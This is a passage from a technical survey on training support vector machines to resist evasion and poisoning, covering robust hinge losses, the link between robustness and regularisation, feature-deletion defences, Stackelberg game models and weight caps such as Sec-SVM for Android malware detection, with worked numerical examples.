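with a minus sign where the robust hinge loss has a plus. Their reasoning is that a noisy example on the wrong side probably started out on the right one, so training should not pay much attention to it. That makes sense for instrument error, but it is the wrong way round for evasion. The malicious point (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.7 in the running example and has an ordinary loss of 0.3. With an allowance of 0.5, Bi and Zhang's loss is zero, while the worst-case loss is 0.8.

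In Bi and Zhang's experiments, their method made fewer errors than a standard SVM when the training data were noisy. In one experiment, they drew training points in the plane, added random noise that was larger for some points near the true boundary, and tested on 10,000 points without noise. Averaged over 50 runs with 20 training points, the error fell from 8.9% for a standard SVM to 6.1%. With 150 training points, it fell from 2.1% to 1.6%. They also trained on 500 randomly rotated handwritten digits to tell odd numbers from even ones, and the error fell from 18.91% to 16.10%. None of these tests included an attacker, so they do not measure robust accuracy. Bi and Zhang contrast their approach, which uses the most likely noise, with one that prepares for the worst noise.

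The worst-noise approach they had in mind was that of Bhattacharyya, Shivaswamy and Smola (2004), in *A Second Order Cone programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data*, who assumed that each uncertain input follows a normal distribution. Two years later, Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006), in *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, dropped the normality assumption. They need only the mean x̄ᵢ and covariance Σᵢ of each input. Let κ be the probability with which the example must meet its margin requirement, whatever distribution has that mean and covariance. A version of Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how much probability can lie far from the mean, turns this into

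yᵢ f(x̄ᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ + γ‖Σᵢ^½ w‖₂, with γ = √(κ/(1 − κ))

The same constraint results from requiring an ellipsoid around x̄ᵢ to lie on the correct side, with Σᵢ setting its shape and γ its size. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, with standard deviation σ, the ellipsoid is a ball and the extra term is γσ‖w‖₂. This is the robust hinge loss with ε = γσ. For κ = 0.9, γ is 3, so ε = 0.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.17. If the designer knows that the noise is normal, γ drops to 1.28 and the ellipsoid shrinks. For κ below one half, the normal version makes γ negative. Shivaswamy and colleagues identify the resulting problem as Bi and Zhang's and point out that it is no longer convex.

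An attacker chooses changes rather than drawing them from a distribution, so the probability κ has no meaning for evasion. The geometric version still applies, because if the whole ellipsoid lies on one side of the boundary, no change inside it can alter the predicted class.

Shivaswamy and colleagues tested the method on images of the digits 3 and 8. They deleted 75% of the pixels from half of the training images, filled the gaps by linear regression, and compared an SVM trained on the repaired images with a robust one that treated the repairs as uncertain. They also deleted 75% of the pixels from the test images. Over ten repetitions, the robust classifier made fewer errors. It also did better on a measure that counts an error whenever any part of the ellipsoid crosses the boundary, which is the error under the worst change in the ellipsoid. However, the deletions were random, whereas an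 attacker would delete the pixels that matter most to the classifier.

### A shared budget becomes ordinary regularisation

Suppose that the attacker has a single allowance c for the whole training set, so that ‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δ_m‖ ≤ c. This is a total budget. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, a paper that others often cite by its 2009 journal date, proved what it does to a linear SVM. If no boundary separates the training data perfectly, then for every w and b

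worst-case hinge loss = Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)) + c‖w‖\*

Minimising the worst-case loss without a regulariser is the same as minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the weights. SVM textbooks justify this penalty as a way to get a wide margin, but it also protects against a bounded disturbance. Xu and colleagues note that Bertsimas and Fertis found the linear result independently in 2008.

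The first half of the proof shows that the attacker can always do this much damage. Because the data are not separable, for any fixed w and b at least one training example is not on its correct side, so its hinge loss is at least 1. By using the whole budget on that example, the attacker can lower its y f(x) by c‖w‖\*. Its loss was already positive, so it rises by exactly the same amount.

The second half of the proof shows that the attacker cannot increase the total loss any further. Suppose the attacker divides the budget c among the examples, allocating cᵢ to example i. This lowers yᵢ f(xᵢ) by at most cᵢ‖w‖\*. The hinge loss rises by no more than yᵢ f(xᵢ) falls, so the loss on that example rises by at most cᵢ‖w‖\*. Summed over all examples, the increase is at most c‖w‖\*. This upper bound matches the lower bound from the first half, which proves the equality.

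An attacker who may change only one example, by up to c, therefore does as much damage as one who can spread c over all of them. Xu and colleagues' theorem covers both cases and a family of uncertainty sets in between. They also prove a version for kernels, in which the changes happen in kernel space.

The proof uses non-separability only in its first half, and a weaker condition would be enough: some example must have y f(x) ≤ 1, so that any further drop in y f(x) raises the loss. On separable data, some choices of w and b put all the examples beyond the margin, and the attacker then uses part of the budget just to bring an example back to the margin, which adds no loss. For example, if the data are only the points (1, 1) and (2, 0), with scores of 1.4 and 1.2, there is no ordinary loss. With the Euclidean norm and c = 0.5, the formula gives a worst-case loss of 0.5. The attacker's best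 option is to use the whole budget on (2, 0), but the first 0.2 has no effect, so the loss is only 0.3 and the formula is only an upper bound.

Textbook SVMs penalise ½‖w‖₂² and not ‖w‖₂, but the two versions have the same solutions for matching constants. The match is easy to find by comparing gradients. An SVM that trains with the constant C and ends up with weights w has the solution it would have had with a total Euclidean budget of

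c = ‖w‖₂ / C

Suppose C = 1, the trained weights have length 1, and the training set has 500 examples that no boundary separates. The SVM then has the lowest possible worst-case loss against an attacker who can move the examples by a combined distance of 1, an average of 0.002 per example.

### One budget for each input, or one for all

The two kinds of budget put the penalty in different places:

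- **Per-sample budget:** Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ) + ε‖w‖\*)
- **Total budget:** Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)) + c‖w‖\*

With a total budget, examples that score 1.01 and 3 both have zero loss. With a per-sample budget and ε‖w‖\* = 0.5, the example at 1.01 has a loss of 0.49, because an attacker could push it well inside the margin, while the one at 3 still has zero loss. Ordinary regularisation therefore does not protect every input by a fixed amount. The data and C determine the width of the margin it leaves, so the defender cannot choose a particular width.

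The three malicious points from the first section make the comparison concrete. The table shows hinge losses under the Euclidean norm.

| What the attacker may do | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Move all points by 0.5 combined | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Move each point by 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Move all points by 1.5 combined | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

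For any data set, the worst-case loss when the attacker has a budget of ε for each example lies between the losses for total budgets of ε and mε. The per-sample budget allows every attack that a total of ε allows, and a total of mε allows every attack that the per-sample budget does. If every example is inside the margin or on the wrong side even before the attack, the per-sample loss equals the ordinary loss plus mε‖w‖\*. On noisy data, where this is true of many examples, per-sample training should therefore look much like strong regularisation.

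*An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) tests a robust SVM on wine-quality data, using an uncertainty set designed for features that cannot be negative. The robust SVM has no separate regulariser. As the uncertainty set grew, its test accuracy changed in nearly the same way as an ordinary SVM's did as C was reduced. A defender with such data might get most of the benefit from tuning C, although the experiment measured accuracy on unaltered test data and not under attack.

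Xu and colleagues argue that earlier models with per-sample budgets are too pessimistic because they let the worst disturbance affect many examples at once in a coordinated way. The smallest per-sample set that contains a total budget of c must allow each example the full c, so the combined disturbance across m examples can reach mc. The resulting penalty can be up to m times as large, and it grows with the training set. They add that when the disturbance is neutral noise, an ordinary regularised SVM often does better than one with per-sample budgets.

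The argument is convincing for noise, because measurement errors on 500 examples will rarely all point in the direction that hurts the classifier most. Xu and colleagues were mainly interested in this kind of noise. They use the theorem to explain why regularised SVMs work on new data, by treating the test set as a disturbed copy of the training set. As the data grow, almost every test example has a training example of the same class nearby, so the disturbance to most examples is small.

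The argument fails for evasion because the attacker's changes are coordinated. A spammer who has found out that "invoice" lowers the score can put the word into every message, and doing so in one message does not make it harder in the next. Xu and colleagues mention spam senders who alter their messages as a reason for min–max training. The per-sample budget fits such a sender, who is limited by how much each message can change and still serve its purpose but has no total amount of change to divide among messages.

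Part of the criticism still holds, because giving every training example a budget assumes that benign inputs also move towards the malicious side, and legitimate senders rarely try to make their mail look like spam. The formula allows a different εᵢ for each example, as Nguyen and colleagues' version does, so a defender can set εᵢ to zero for benign examples. The boundary then moves towards those examples, which makes evasion harder but causes more false alarms.

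Later papers do not always distinguish the two models. Nguyen and colleagues credit the per-sample model to Xu and colleagues, but Xu and colleagues attribute it to earlier authors and propose an alternative to it. The per-sample model is also still used for measurement error. *A Robust Support Vector Machine Approach for Raman COVID-19 Data Classification* (2025), for example, places a norm-bounded set around each observation.

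### Distributionally robust SVMs

Much of the recent theory lets the attacker alter the data distribution instead of individual examples. In distributionally robust training, the defender minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions within a distance r of the training data, where each of the m training examples has weight 1/m. The distance used is usually the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the weight moved times how far it travels.

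If labels cannot change and inputs can move anywhere, the worst expected hinge loss is

(1/m) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)) + r‖w‖\*

This is Xu and colleagues' formula divided by m, with c = mr. A general result of this kind from 2019 covers convex losses that do not rise too steeply, including the hinge loss. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) rely on it in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*.

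The distributional version no longer needs non-separable data, because the attacker can now split an example. For the separable points (1, 1) and (2, 0) above, moving whole examples by a combined distance of 0.5 caused a loss of only 0.3. Moving 1% of the example at (2, 0) by a distance of 50 uses the same budget, since 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. The score of that 1% drops from 1.2 to −48.8, which adds 0.01 × 49.8 = 0.498 to the loss. As the attacker moves smaller pieces over longer distances, the loss approaches the full 0.5.

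This makes the formula neater but the attacker less realistic, because no spammer moves 1% of a message a very large distance. Like a total budget, a Wasserstein budget limits the average movement, so it protects each individual input no more than ordinary regularisation does.

The distributional view offers a way to choose the penalty. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) assumes that the designer already has weights from related tasks, and rules out any change that would alter the scores from those weights. The penalty then depends on how far w is from the nearest combination of the earlier weights, rather than on the size of w. This is useful against evasion only if attackers cannot alter the earlier scores, which the designer would have to establish separately.

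Li and colleagues combine the distributional attacker with poisoning. In their model, an adversary first replaces a small share of the training examples with arbitrary ones, and the distribution shifts again at test time. The norm penalty handles the shift at test time. To handle the poisoned examples, their algorithm updates the weights using estimates of the averages over the training inputs that a few extreme points cannot distort. If the clean data do not spread too widely, the error in the worst-case loss grows at most in proportion to the square root of the poisoned share. This theoretical guarantee covers both training data and test inputs, which none of the label-flip defences in the previous section offers. For evasion, however, it still applies only to the average loss.

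Another weakness is that the attack that raises the hinge loss most does not always cause the most mistakes. Suppose the attacker has a total budget of 2 for moving the three malicious points in the table, which are 1.4, 1.2 and 0.7 away from the boundary. The hinge loss is highest when the attacker uses the whole budget on (0.5, 0.5), which flips one label. The attacker could instead flip two labels by moving that point slightly more than 0.7 and (2, 0) slightly more than 1.2.

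*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) studies the worst-case error rate and how it differs from the losses used in training. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2023) showed that, for linear classifiers, minimising the worst-case error rate amounts to minimising a regularised ramp loss. The ramp loss is a hinge loss with a ceiling, so once an example reaches that ceiling, an attacker cannot increase its loss by pushing it further onto the wrong side. But the ceiling also makes the objective non-convex, so training is no longer guaranteed to find the best solution.

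## What changes when the training models a particular attacker?

The robust hinge loss lets every training example move equally far in every direction, which fits spam and fraud poorly. Spammers cannot alter other people's legitimate mail, and word counts cannot fall below zero. Large changes can also make an attack less useful to the attacker. *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a thief with a stolen credit card, who can make a purchase look ordinary by spending less but then gains less from the theft.

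A norm ball can also be a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Suppose the features are word counts and the spammer misspells a word throughout a message. The word's count changes by 1 if it occurs once and by 5 if it occurs five times, although search-and-replace makes both equally easy. Training can instead use an uncertainty set that describes a particular attacker. For the sets below, the worst case is still easy to compute for a linear SVM, and training stays convex.

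### Deleting the most useful features

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) consider an adversary who can delete up to K features of each input by setting them to zero. They had accidents in mind as well as attacks. For example, camera pixels fail, and a word that indicates spam one month may be absent from spam the next.

Deleting feature j lowers y f(x) by y wⱼ xⱼ. The worst deletion therefore removes the K features for which this product is largest, and the worst-case loss is

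max(0, 1 − y f(x) + s)

where s is the sum of the K largest values of y wⱼ xⱼ. In the running example, with w = (0.6, 0.8), the two features of the malicious point (1, 1) contribute 0.6 and 0.8 to its score. With K = 1, the attacker deletes the second feature and the score drops from 1.4 to 0.6. The ordinary hinge loss of this point is zero, but its worst-case loss is 0.4.

Deletion ranks the points differently from distance. The point (2, 0) is 1.2 away from the boundary and (0.5, 0.5) is only 0.7 away. But the whole score of (2, 0) comes from one feature, so a single deletion can reduce it to zero, while (0.5, 0.5) would still have a score of 0.3.

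Training cannot go through all possible deletions one by one. With 57 features and K = 10, there are about 43 billion of them for each example. Globerson and Roweis use the duality of linear programming to write s as a minimum instead:

s = the minimum of K z + Σⱼ vⱼ, subject to z + vⱼ ≥ y wⱼ xⱼ and vⱼ ≥ 0

Here z is a threshold, and vⱼ is the amount by which feature j's contribution exceeds it. For the point (1, 1) and K = 1, a threshold of 0.7 leaves an excess of 0.1 on the second feature, which gives 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, the correct value of s. A threshold of 0.5 leaves excesses of 0.1 and 0.3 and gives 0.9, which is too high. Because training already minimises the loss, the solver can choose z and v together with w. Globerson and Roweis call the resulting quadratic program FDROP.

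FDROP needs more variables than an ordinary linear SVM. Each training example has its own threshold and its own list of excesses, so the number of variables grows with the number of examples times the number of features, rather than with their sum. Globerson and Roweis considered FDROP feasible for about a thousand examples with a thousand features. They left kernels as an open problem, because the method has to delete individual input features and an SVM with a kernel works only with inner products.

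They also considered a weaker adversary who must delete the same features from every example. This problem is convex too, but they found no efficient alternative to trying every combination of features to find the worst deletion. For spam, the stronger adversary is the better model because a spammer can disguise each message differently.

In their tests, FDROP lost less accuracy than an ordinary linear SVM when features disappeared:

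- **Artificial data:** One of 20 features was far more informative than the others, and the test data lacked it with increasing probability. The error of the ordinary SVM rose with that probability, while FDROP's error with K = 1 stayed roughly constant.
- **Handwritten digits:** They trained on 50 images per digit for 12 pairs of digits that are hard to tell apart, then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from the test images. FDROP's error rose more slowly.
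- **Spam:** On Spambase, a public set of 4,601 emails with 57 features, FDROP made fewer errors even when nothing was missing. They had only 50 training emails, so the ordinary SVM may have overfitted. On one author's own mail, FDROP was better up to about 20 deletions out of 185 terms, after which neither classifier beat guessing the commoner class.

But the deletions in the digit test were random, not chosen by an attacker. Globerson and Roweis also chose K using separate data with as many features deleted as in the test data, so the defender knew in advance how many features would be deleted.

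### Features that are harder to delete

Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, ran a harder test in which the simulated adversary looks at the classifier's weights and deletes the most valuable features of each input. Each feature j also has its own value vⱼ, and the adversary may delete any set of features whose values add up to at most N. If the two features in the running example have values 1 and 2 and N = 1, the adversary can delete only the first feature of (1, 1), so the score drops to 0.8 instead of 0.6.

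The method requires a larger score when more of the input is intact. If V is the total value of the remaining features and P is the smallest total the adversary can leave, the example must score at least V/P on the correct side. Here P is 2. The intact point has V = 3, so it should score at least 1.5, and it falls short by 0.1. After the deletion V = 2, so it should score at least 1, and it falls short by 0.2. Its loss is the larger shortfall, 0.2. The method also caps the size of every weight, instead of penalising the Euclidean length of w, so that no single feature can dominate.

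Duality turns this into a linear program of manageable size. The program is exact if every value is 0 or 1. Otherwise, its optimum differs from the true one by at most the cap on the weights, for inputs of length 1 or less. Solving time grows linearly with the number of examples and quadratically with the number of features. On the MNIST digits, solving it needed a server with 16 GB of memory.

Dekel and colleagues therefore offer an alternative that takes less computation, based on the perceptron, a classic algorithm that learns from one example at a time. At each step, the adversary deletes the features whose removal causes the greatest loss. If any loss results, the algorithm adjusts the weights of the remaining features and cuts back any weight that exceeds the cap. The final classifier is the average of the classifiers from every step. This variant uses a fixed amount of memory however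 many examples there are.

Both methods have statistical guarantees for new inputs that the adversary has altered. For the perceptron variant, the expected worst-case hinge loss is close to the lowest that any weights under the cap can achieve, and the gap shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of features divided by the number of examples.

One of their experiments shows that an ordinary SVM can rely too heavily on highly predictive features. They took 1,000 examples with 20 ordinary features, flipped each label with probability 0.2, and added two features that each revealed the label. When the adversary removed one of the two, both the ordinary SVM and the linear program still made no errors. When it removed both, the SVM's error rose to 47.7%, close to guessing, because the SVM had put almost all its weight on them. The linear program's error was 22%, just above the best possible.

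On real data, Dekel and colleagues compared their methods with an ordinary SVM and with a faster version of Globerson and Roweis's method, published by Teo and co-workers in 2008. When features were deleted, both new methods beat the SVM on all four data sets. They did no better than the older robust method on breast-cancer records with 10 features or on Spambase, but did clearly better on two sets of digit images with 256 and 784 features. Images contain more redundant information, so the remaining features can better make up for the deleted ones.

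The digit results depend on the value assigned to each pixel, however. Dekel and colleagues base this value on how much the pixel reveals about the label and limit the total value the adversary can delete, so it can delete fewer pixels if they are informative. They report that when all pixels in MNIST had equal value, the adversary could severely harm every classifier they tried, even under a tight limit. Unequal values make sense for a camera with better sensors in the centre of the image, but a spammer can misspell the most informative word as easily as any other.

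They also tested adversaries who replace features with random noise instead of zeros. With many features, noise is not much worse than deletion, because random errors partly cancel. Their total effect grows only with the square root of the number of corrupted features, while the combined evidence from intact features grows in proportion to their number. A spammer's insertions would not cancel this way.

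### Moving only the malicious inputs

Zhou and colleagues leave benign examples where they are and allow malicious ones to move within limits that depend on their starting point. They propose two attack models. In the free-range model, the attacker knows only the smallest and largest values each feature can take, minⱼ and maxⱼ. The change δⱼ to feature j must satisfy

C_f (minⱼ − xⱼ) ≤ δⱼ ≤ C_f (maxⱼ − xⱼ)

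The constant C_f, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the attack. At C_f = 0.5, every feature can move up to halfway to either end of its range. To lower the score most, the attacker moves features with positive weights towards their minimum and features with negative weights towards their maximum. If both features in the running example range from 0 to 1, the point (1, 1) moves to (0.5, 0.5) and its score drops from 1.4 to 0.7.

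In the restrained model, the attacker moves each malicious input towards a benign-looking target g, such as the average of the benign examples. The change must satisfy

0 ≤ (gⱼ − xⱼ) δⱼ ≤ C_ξ (1 − C_δ |gⱼ − xⱼ| / (|xⱼ| + |gⱼ|)) (gⱼ − xⱼ)²

The left-hand inequality means that a feature can move only towards its target. Dividing the right-hand one by the distance to the target shows how far. The feature may cover at most the share

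rⱼ = C_ξ (1 − C_δ |gⱼ − xⱼ| / (|xⱼ| + |gⱼ|))

of the way. Both constants lie between 0 and 1. A larger C_ξ allows more movement, and a larger C_δ allows less, especially when the target is far away. The formula expresses the idea that a message that changes too much is no longer useful to the spammer.

With the target at (0.25, 0.25) and C_ξ = 1, the distance ratio for the point (1, 1) is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6 in each feature. At C_δ = 1, each feature can move 40% of the way to the target, to 0.7, which gives a score of 0.98. At C_δ = 0.5, each can move 70% of the way, to 0.475, which gives a score of 0.665.

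This measure of distance is awkward for spam because it limits the attacker's ability to add new words, even though adding harmless words is one of the easiest things a spammer can do. If a word is absent from the message, then xⱼ = 0 and the ratio is always 1, however small the target value is. The attacker can then cover only the share C_ξ(1 − C_δ) of the distance to the target value, and at C_δ = 1 cannot add the word at all.

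For either attack model, training solves

minimise ½‖w‖₂² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ) + tᵢ

where tᵢ is the largest drop in score that the attacker can cause. For benign examples tᵢ = 0. For malicious ones it is

- **Free-range:** tᵢ = C_f Σⱼ max(wⱼ(xᵢⱼ − minⱼ), −wⱼ(maxⱼ − xᵢⱼ))
- **Restrained:** tᵢ = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ max(0, wⱼ(xᵢⱼ − gᵢⱼ))

Both are sums of maxima of linear functions of w, so adding a few variables and linear constraints turns training into an ordinary quadratic program. The defender can also give each feature its own constant and set it to zero for features the attacker cannot change.

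### What if the attacker model is wrong?

A common objection to all these defences is that real attackers do not follow the defender's model. Zhou and colleagues tested this with an attack that matched neither of the attacker models used in training. They paired each malicious test input with a random benign one and moved every feature the same fraction of the way towards it. When that fraction is 1, the altered input is a copy of the benign one, so no classifier can detect it.

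The experiments used Spambase and a set of 350,000 web pages, some of them spam, with 254 features that count byte values. The training sets contained about 230 emails for Spambase and about 3,500 pages for web spam. The table shows the accuracy over both classes, averaged over ten runs.

| Data set and training | No attack | Share 0.3 | Share 0.5 | Share 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, ordinary SVM | 88.1% | 80.9% | 74.2% | 68.0% |
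| Spambase, free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 87.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% | 80.4% |
| Spambase, restrained, C_δ = 0.5 | 87.4% | 86.0% | 84.9% | 80.4% |
| Web spam, ordinary SVM | 87.4% | 76.9% | 64.4% | 53.4% |
| Web spam, free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 68.4% | 64.9% | 61.7% | 65.8% |
| Web spam, restrained, C_ξ = 0.5 | 85.5% | 83.3% | 77.2% | 64.1% |

The ordinary SVM's figures come from the runs alongside the free-range tests. Its figures from the runs alongside the restrained tests differ from these by up to about two percentage points.

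On Spambase, using the wrong attacker model did little harm. Either defence lowered performance by about one percentage point without an attack and raised it by roughly ten at a share of 0.5. The restrained model also worked well on web spam. So a defence can help even if the real attack differs in form from the one it was trained for.

Overestimating the attacker's strength was more damaging. On web spam, free-range training at C_f = 0.5 lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points when there was no attack. At C_f = 0.7 and above, accuracy was 60.6% at every attack strength, as one would expect from a classifier that gives every page the same label. This collapse makes sense because, as C_f approaches 1, the attacker can turn a malicious input into any input, including a benign one. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping C_f at 0.3 or below, but on web spam even 0.3 lowered accuracy by 11 points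 without an attack.

The artificial data show why the two real data sets behave so differently. Zhou and colleagues generated two classes of points in the plane, once well apart and once overlapping. When the classes were well apart, free-range training at C_f = 0.5 lowered the accuracy without an attack only from 100% to 99.6% and raised the accuracy at a share of 0.7 from 50.2% to 93.0%. When the classes overlapped, the same setting cut the accuracy without an attack from 93.2% to 65.4%, because benign points already fill the region that the defender reserves for malicious ones.

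On the overlapping data, the accuracy of restrained training stayed within one percentage point of the ordinary SVM's at every setting. Zhou and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the results were more likely close because the simulated attacker could barely move the points. The points lay around the origin, and Zhou and colleagues had set C_δ = 1, which forbids any change to a feature whose current value and target have opposite signs.

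They also write that restrained training does not reduce accuracy on web spam when there is no attack. In their results, this is true only for mild settings. At C_ξ = 0.9, accuracy falls from 87.1% to 82.2%.

These tests address only part of the objection, because the simulated attacker doesn't use the classifier to choose its changes. It moves every feature towards a random benign input, so much of the change falls on features that carry little weight. A real attacker with access to the filter, or to a good substitute for it, would look for changes that the training did not cover.

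Suppose a third feature records whether a message contains "meeting", with a weight of −2, and the spam message (1, 1, 0) lacks the word. Deleting one feature lowers the message's score from 1.4 to 0.6, but adding "meeting" lowers it to −0.6. The third weight doesn't affect this message's deletion loss, because the word is already absent. Globerson and Roweis's training indirectly discourages such a large weight, since it also deletes features from benign examples, some of which may depend on "meeting", but it doesn't guarantee protection against insertions.

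### Attackers with their own goals

So far, the attacker's gain has been the defender's loss, and the attacker has used the whole budget whether or not the effort was worthwhile. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, argue that this zero-sum view is often too pessimistic. For example, a fraudster's goal of making money from stolen account details conflicts with an email provider's goal of catching spam with almost no false alarms, but the two goals are not exact opposites.

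The defender and the sender of the data each have their own loss function. The defender's loss increases with classification errors on the altered data and with large weights, and it can penalise blocking a legitimate business email more than missing a spam message. The sender's loss increases with unfavourable classifications and with changes to the inputs. The penalty for a change grows with the squared Euclidean distance between the original and altered inputs in kernel space, and a constant ρ sets its strength.

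The order of moves also matters. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move, and the other sees it before responding. Here the defender commits to a classifier, and the attacker chooses the best response to it. The defender therefore has to find the classifier with the lowest loss after that response. If several responses are equally good for the attacker, the defender assumes the attacker will choose the most harmful one.

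For a linear classifier, the best response moves each input xᵢ to xᵢ + τᵢw. The attacker always moves along w, and τᵢ balances the gain from a lower score against the cost of the change. Suppose the attacker's loss from a score f is log(1 + eᶠ), which is large when the score is high and nearly zero when it is very negative. If all examples count equally, the best response satisfies

τᵢ = −(1/ρ) · 1/(1 + e^(−f(xᵢ) − τᵢ‖w‖₂²))

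With ρ = 2 and the weights of the running example, the malicious point that scores 1.4 moves by 0.37, to a score of 1.03. A malicious point that scores −1 moves by only 0.12, because the filter already lets it through. A zero-sum attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 would move both points by the full 0.5.

The defender can also make the attacker change an input less by using smaller weights, because each unit of change then lowers the score by less. An attacker with a fixed budget changes the input by the same amount whatever the weights are.

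This realism makes training harder. An optimisation problem with another one inside it is NP-hard in general, even if all its objectives and constraints are linear. Brückner and Scheffer simplify the problem by letting the attacker move anywhere in kernel space and requiring the attacker's loss to be smooth and convex. The inner problem then reduces to one equation for each example, like the one above. But the full problem is still non-convex, so a standard solver finds only a local optimum. Their simplification also rules out limits on individual features, such as the ranges in Zhou and colleagues' models.

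The defender also needs to know how hard it is for the attacker to make changes, and a mistake about this can be worse than a wrong budget. If the defender has trained for the worst change within a budget, an attacker who stays within it but has a different goal can cause at most the loss the defender planned for. A Stackelberg defender has no such limit on its loss. If changes are easier for the attacker than the defender assumed, the attacker will move further than expected.

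*Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) has the defender and the attacker move at the same time and derives a "Nash support vector machine" from this game. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. According to Brückner and Scheffer, playing the equilibrium is best for the defender only if there is exactly one equilibrium, the attacker also plays it, and the attacker knows nothing about the classifier in advance. A spammer who can send test messages through the filter violates the last condition, which is a good reason to prefer the version in which the defender moves first.

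### Choosing features with the attacker in mind

A defender also chooses which features the classifier uses. Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *Adversarial Data Mining*, give an example in which the feature that works best before an attack is the worst one afterwards. They reverse Brückner and Scheffer's order, so that the attacker changes the data first and the defender then retrains on the result. Brückner and Scheffer find this order implausible because the attacker reveals the attack before the defender has to choose a classifier. But it does describe a filter that its owner retrains regularly.

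In the example, the classifier uses only one of three features. Each feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that is 1 for benign inputs and higher for malicious ones. The attacker multiplies the feature by a constant they choose. A successful evasion earns at most 1, minus a penalty for every unit of change. The distance between the two means determines the errors before the attack.

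| Feature | Malicious mean | Penalty per unit | Error before the attack | Error at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 3 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| X₂ | 3.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| X₃ | 4 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

X₃ separates the classes best before the attack, but the attacker can change it without penalty. The penalty for changing X₁ is so high that the error stays the same under attack, but X₁ was never very informative. X₂ is the best choice, and a defender who looked only at accuracy or only at the penalty would miss it. The classifier here is not an SVM, but the same trade-off arises with any method.

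With many features, their number matters as well. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, point out that dropping features can leave the accuracy unchanged and still make evasion easier, because the attacker then has fewer features to alter. They choose the set of m features that maximises

G + λS

where G is the accuracy without an attack and S is the average number of changes that a malicious input needs to evade the classifier. The constant λ sets the weight of S, which they divide by its largest value among the candidate sets.

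Suppose a classifier using one set of features is 95% accurate and takes two changes to evade, while a classifier using another set is 94% accurate and takes four. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 0.95 + 0.5 × 2/4 = 1.2 and 0.94 + 0.5 × 4/4 = 1.44, so the less accurate set scores higher.

The algorithm searches for a good set of features by starting with none and adding one at a time, or starting with all of them and removing one at a time. For every candidate set, it trains a classifier and simulates attacks on it. The SVM training is standard, so the method also works with kernels. When the boundary is curved, the simulated attack runs gradient descent from two starting points, the malicious input and the nearest benign example. Starting from the benign example helps when the score around the malicious input is too flat to give a useful gradient.

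Zhang and colleagues tested the method with a linear SVM on emails from the TREC 2007 collection. They used 500 words as features, trained on 2,500 emails and tested on another 2,500, and repeated this five times. The attacker could change up to 20 words per message. The researchers set the threshold to raise a false alarm on 1% of legitimate emails, then compared how much spam the classifiers caught with 100, 200, 300 and 400 features. They tried λ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and chose 0.5, having decided to accept at most a one-point drop in the detection rate when there was no attack.

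Without an attack, their method and ordinary feature selection did about equally well, with no statistically significant differences. Under attack, their method caught significantly more spam in every comparison, including when the attacker had only a substitute classifier trained on 500 emails.

Security improved with almost no loss of accuracy, which is good evidence that ordinary feature selection provides less security than it could. But the attacker in the test changed words one at a time, exactly as the selection procedure had assumed. The only mismatch tested between the assumed attacker and the actual one was limited knowledge, which makes an attacker weaker.

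The method is also slow. Choosing 100 of 500 features by adding one at a time requires evaluating 45,050 candidate sets. With five-fold cross-validation, that means about 225,000 rounds of training, plus the simulated attacks, which is why Zhang and colleagues first cut their vocabulary from more than 20,000 words to 500. They kept the most informative words without regard to the attacker, so the procedure never considered less informative words that were harder to exploit.

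## How much does limiting the largest weight help against malware evasion?

Sec-SVM limits how much each feature can count, whereas feature selection decides which features a classifier uses. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* to harden Drebin, a linear SVM that detects malicious Android apps. An attacker who wants to change few features looks for the ones with the largest weights, so if no weight is large, each change helps the attacker less.

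### Why a cap on the weights demands more changes

Sec-SVM training solves the ordinary SVM problem with one extra condition:

lⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every feature j

The designer chooses the lower bounds lⱼ and the upper bounds uⱼ. Drebin's features are yes/no values, so xⱼ is 1 if the app has feature j and 0 if it does not. Changing feature j therefore shifts the score by exactly |wⱼ|. If no weight is larger than W in absolute value, K changes lower the score by at most K × W, and evading the classifier takes at least

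f(x) / W

changes. With W = 0.5, removing a score of 5 takes at least ten changes. If a few weights are as large as 2.5, two changes may be enough. This is the distance formula from the first section for an attacker with a sum-norm limit, where the dual norm is the largest absolute weight.

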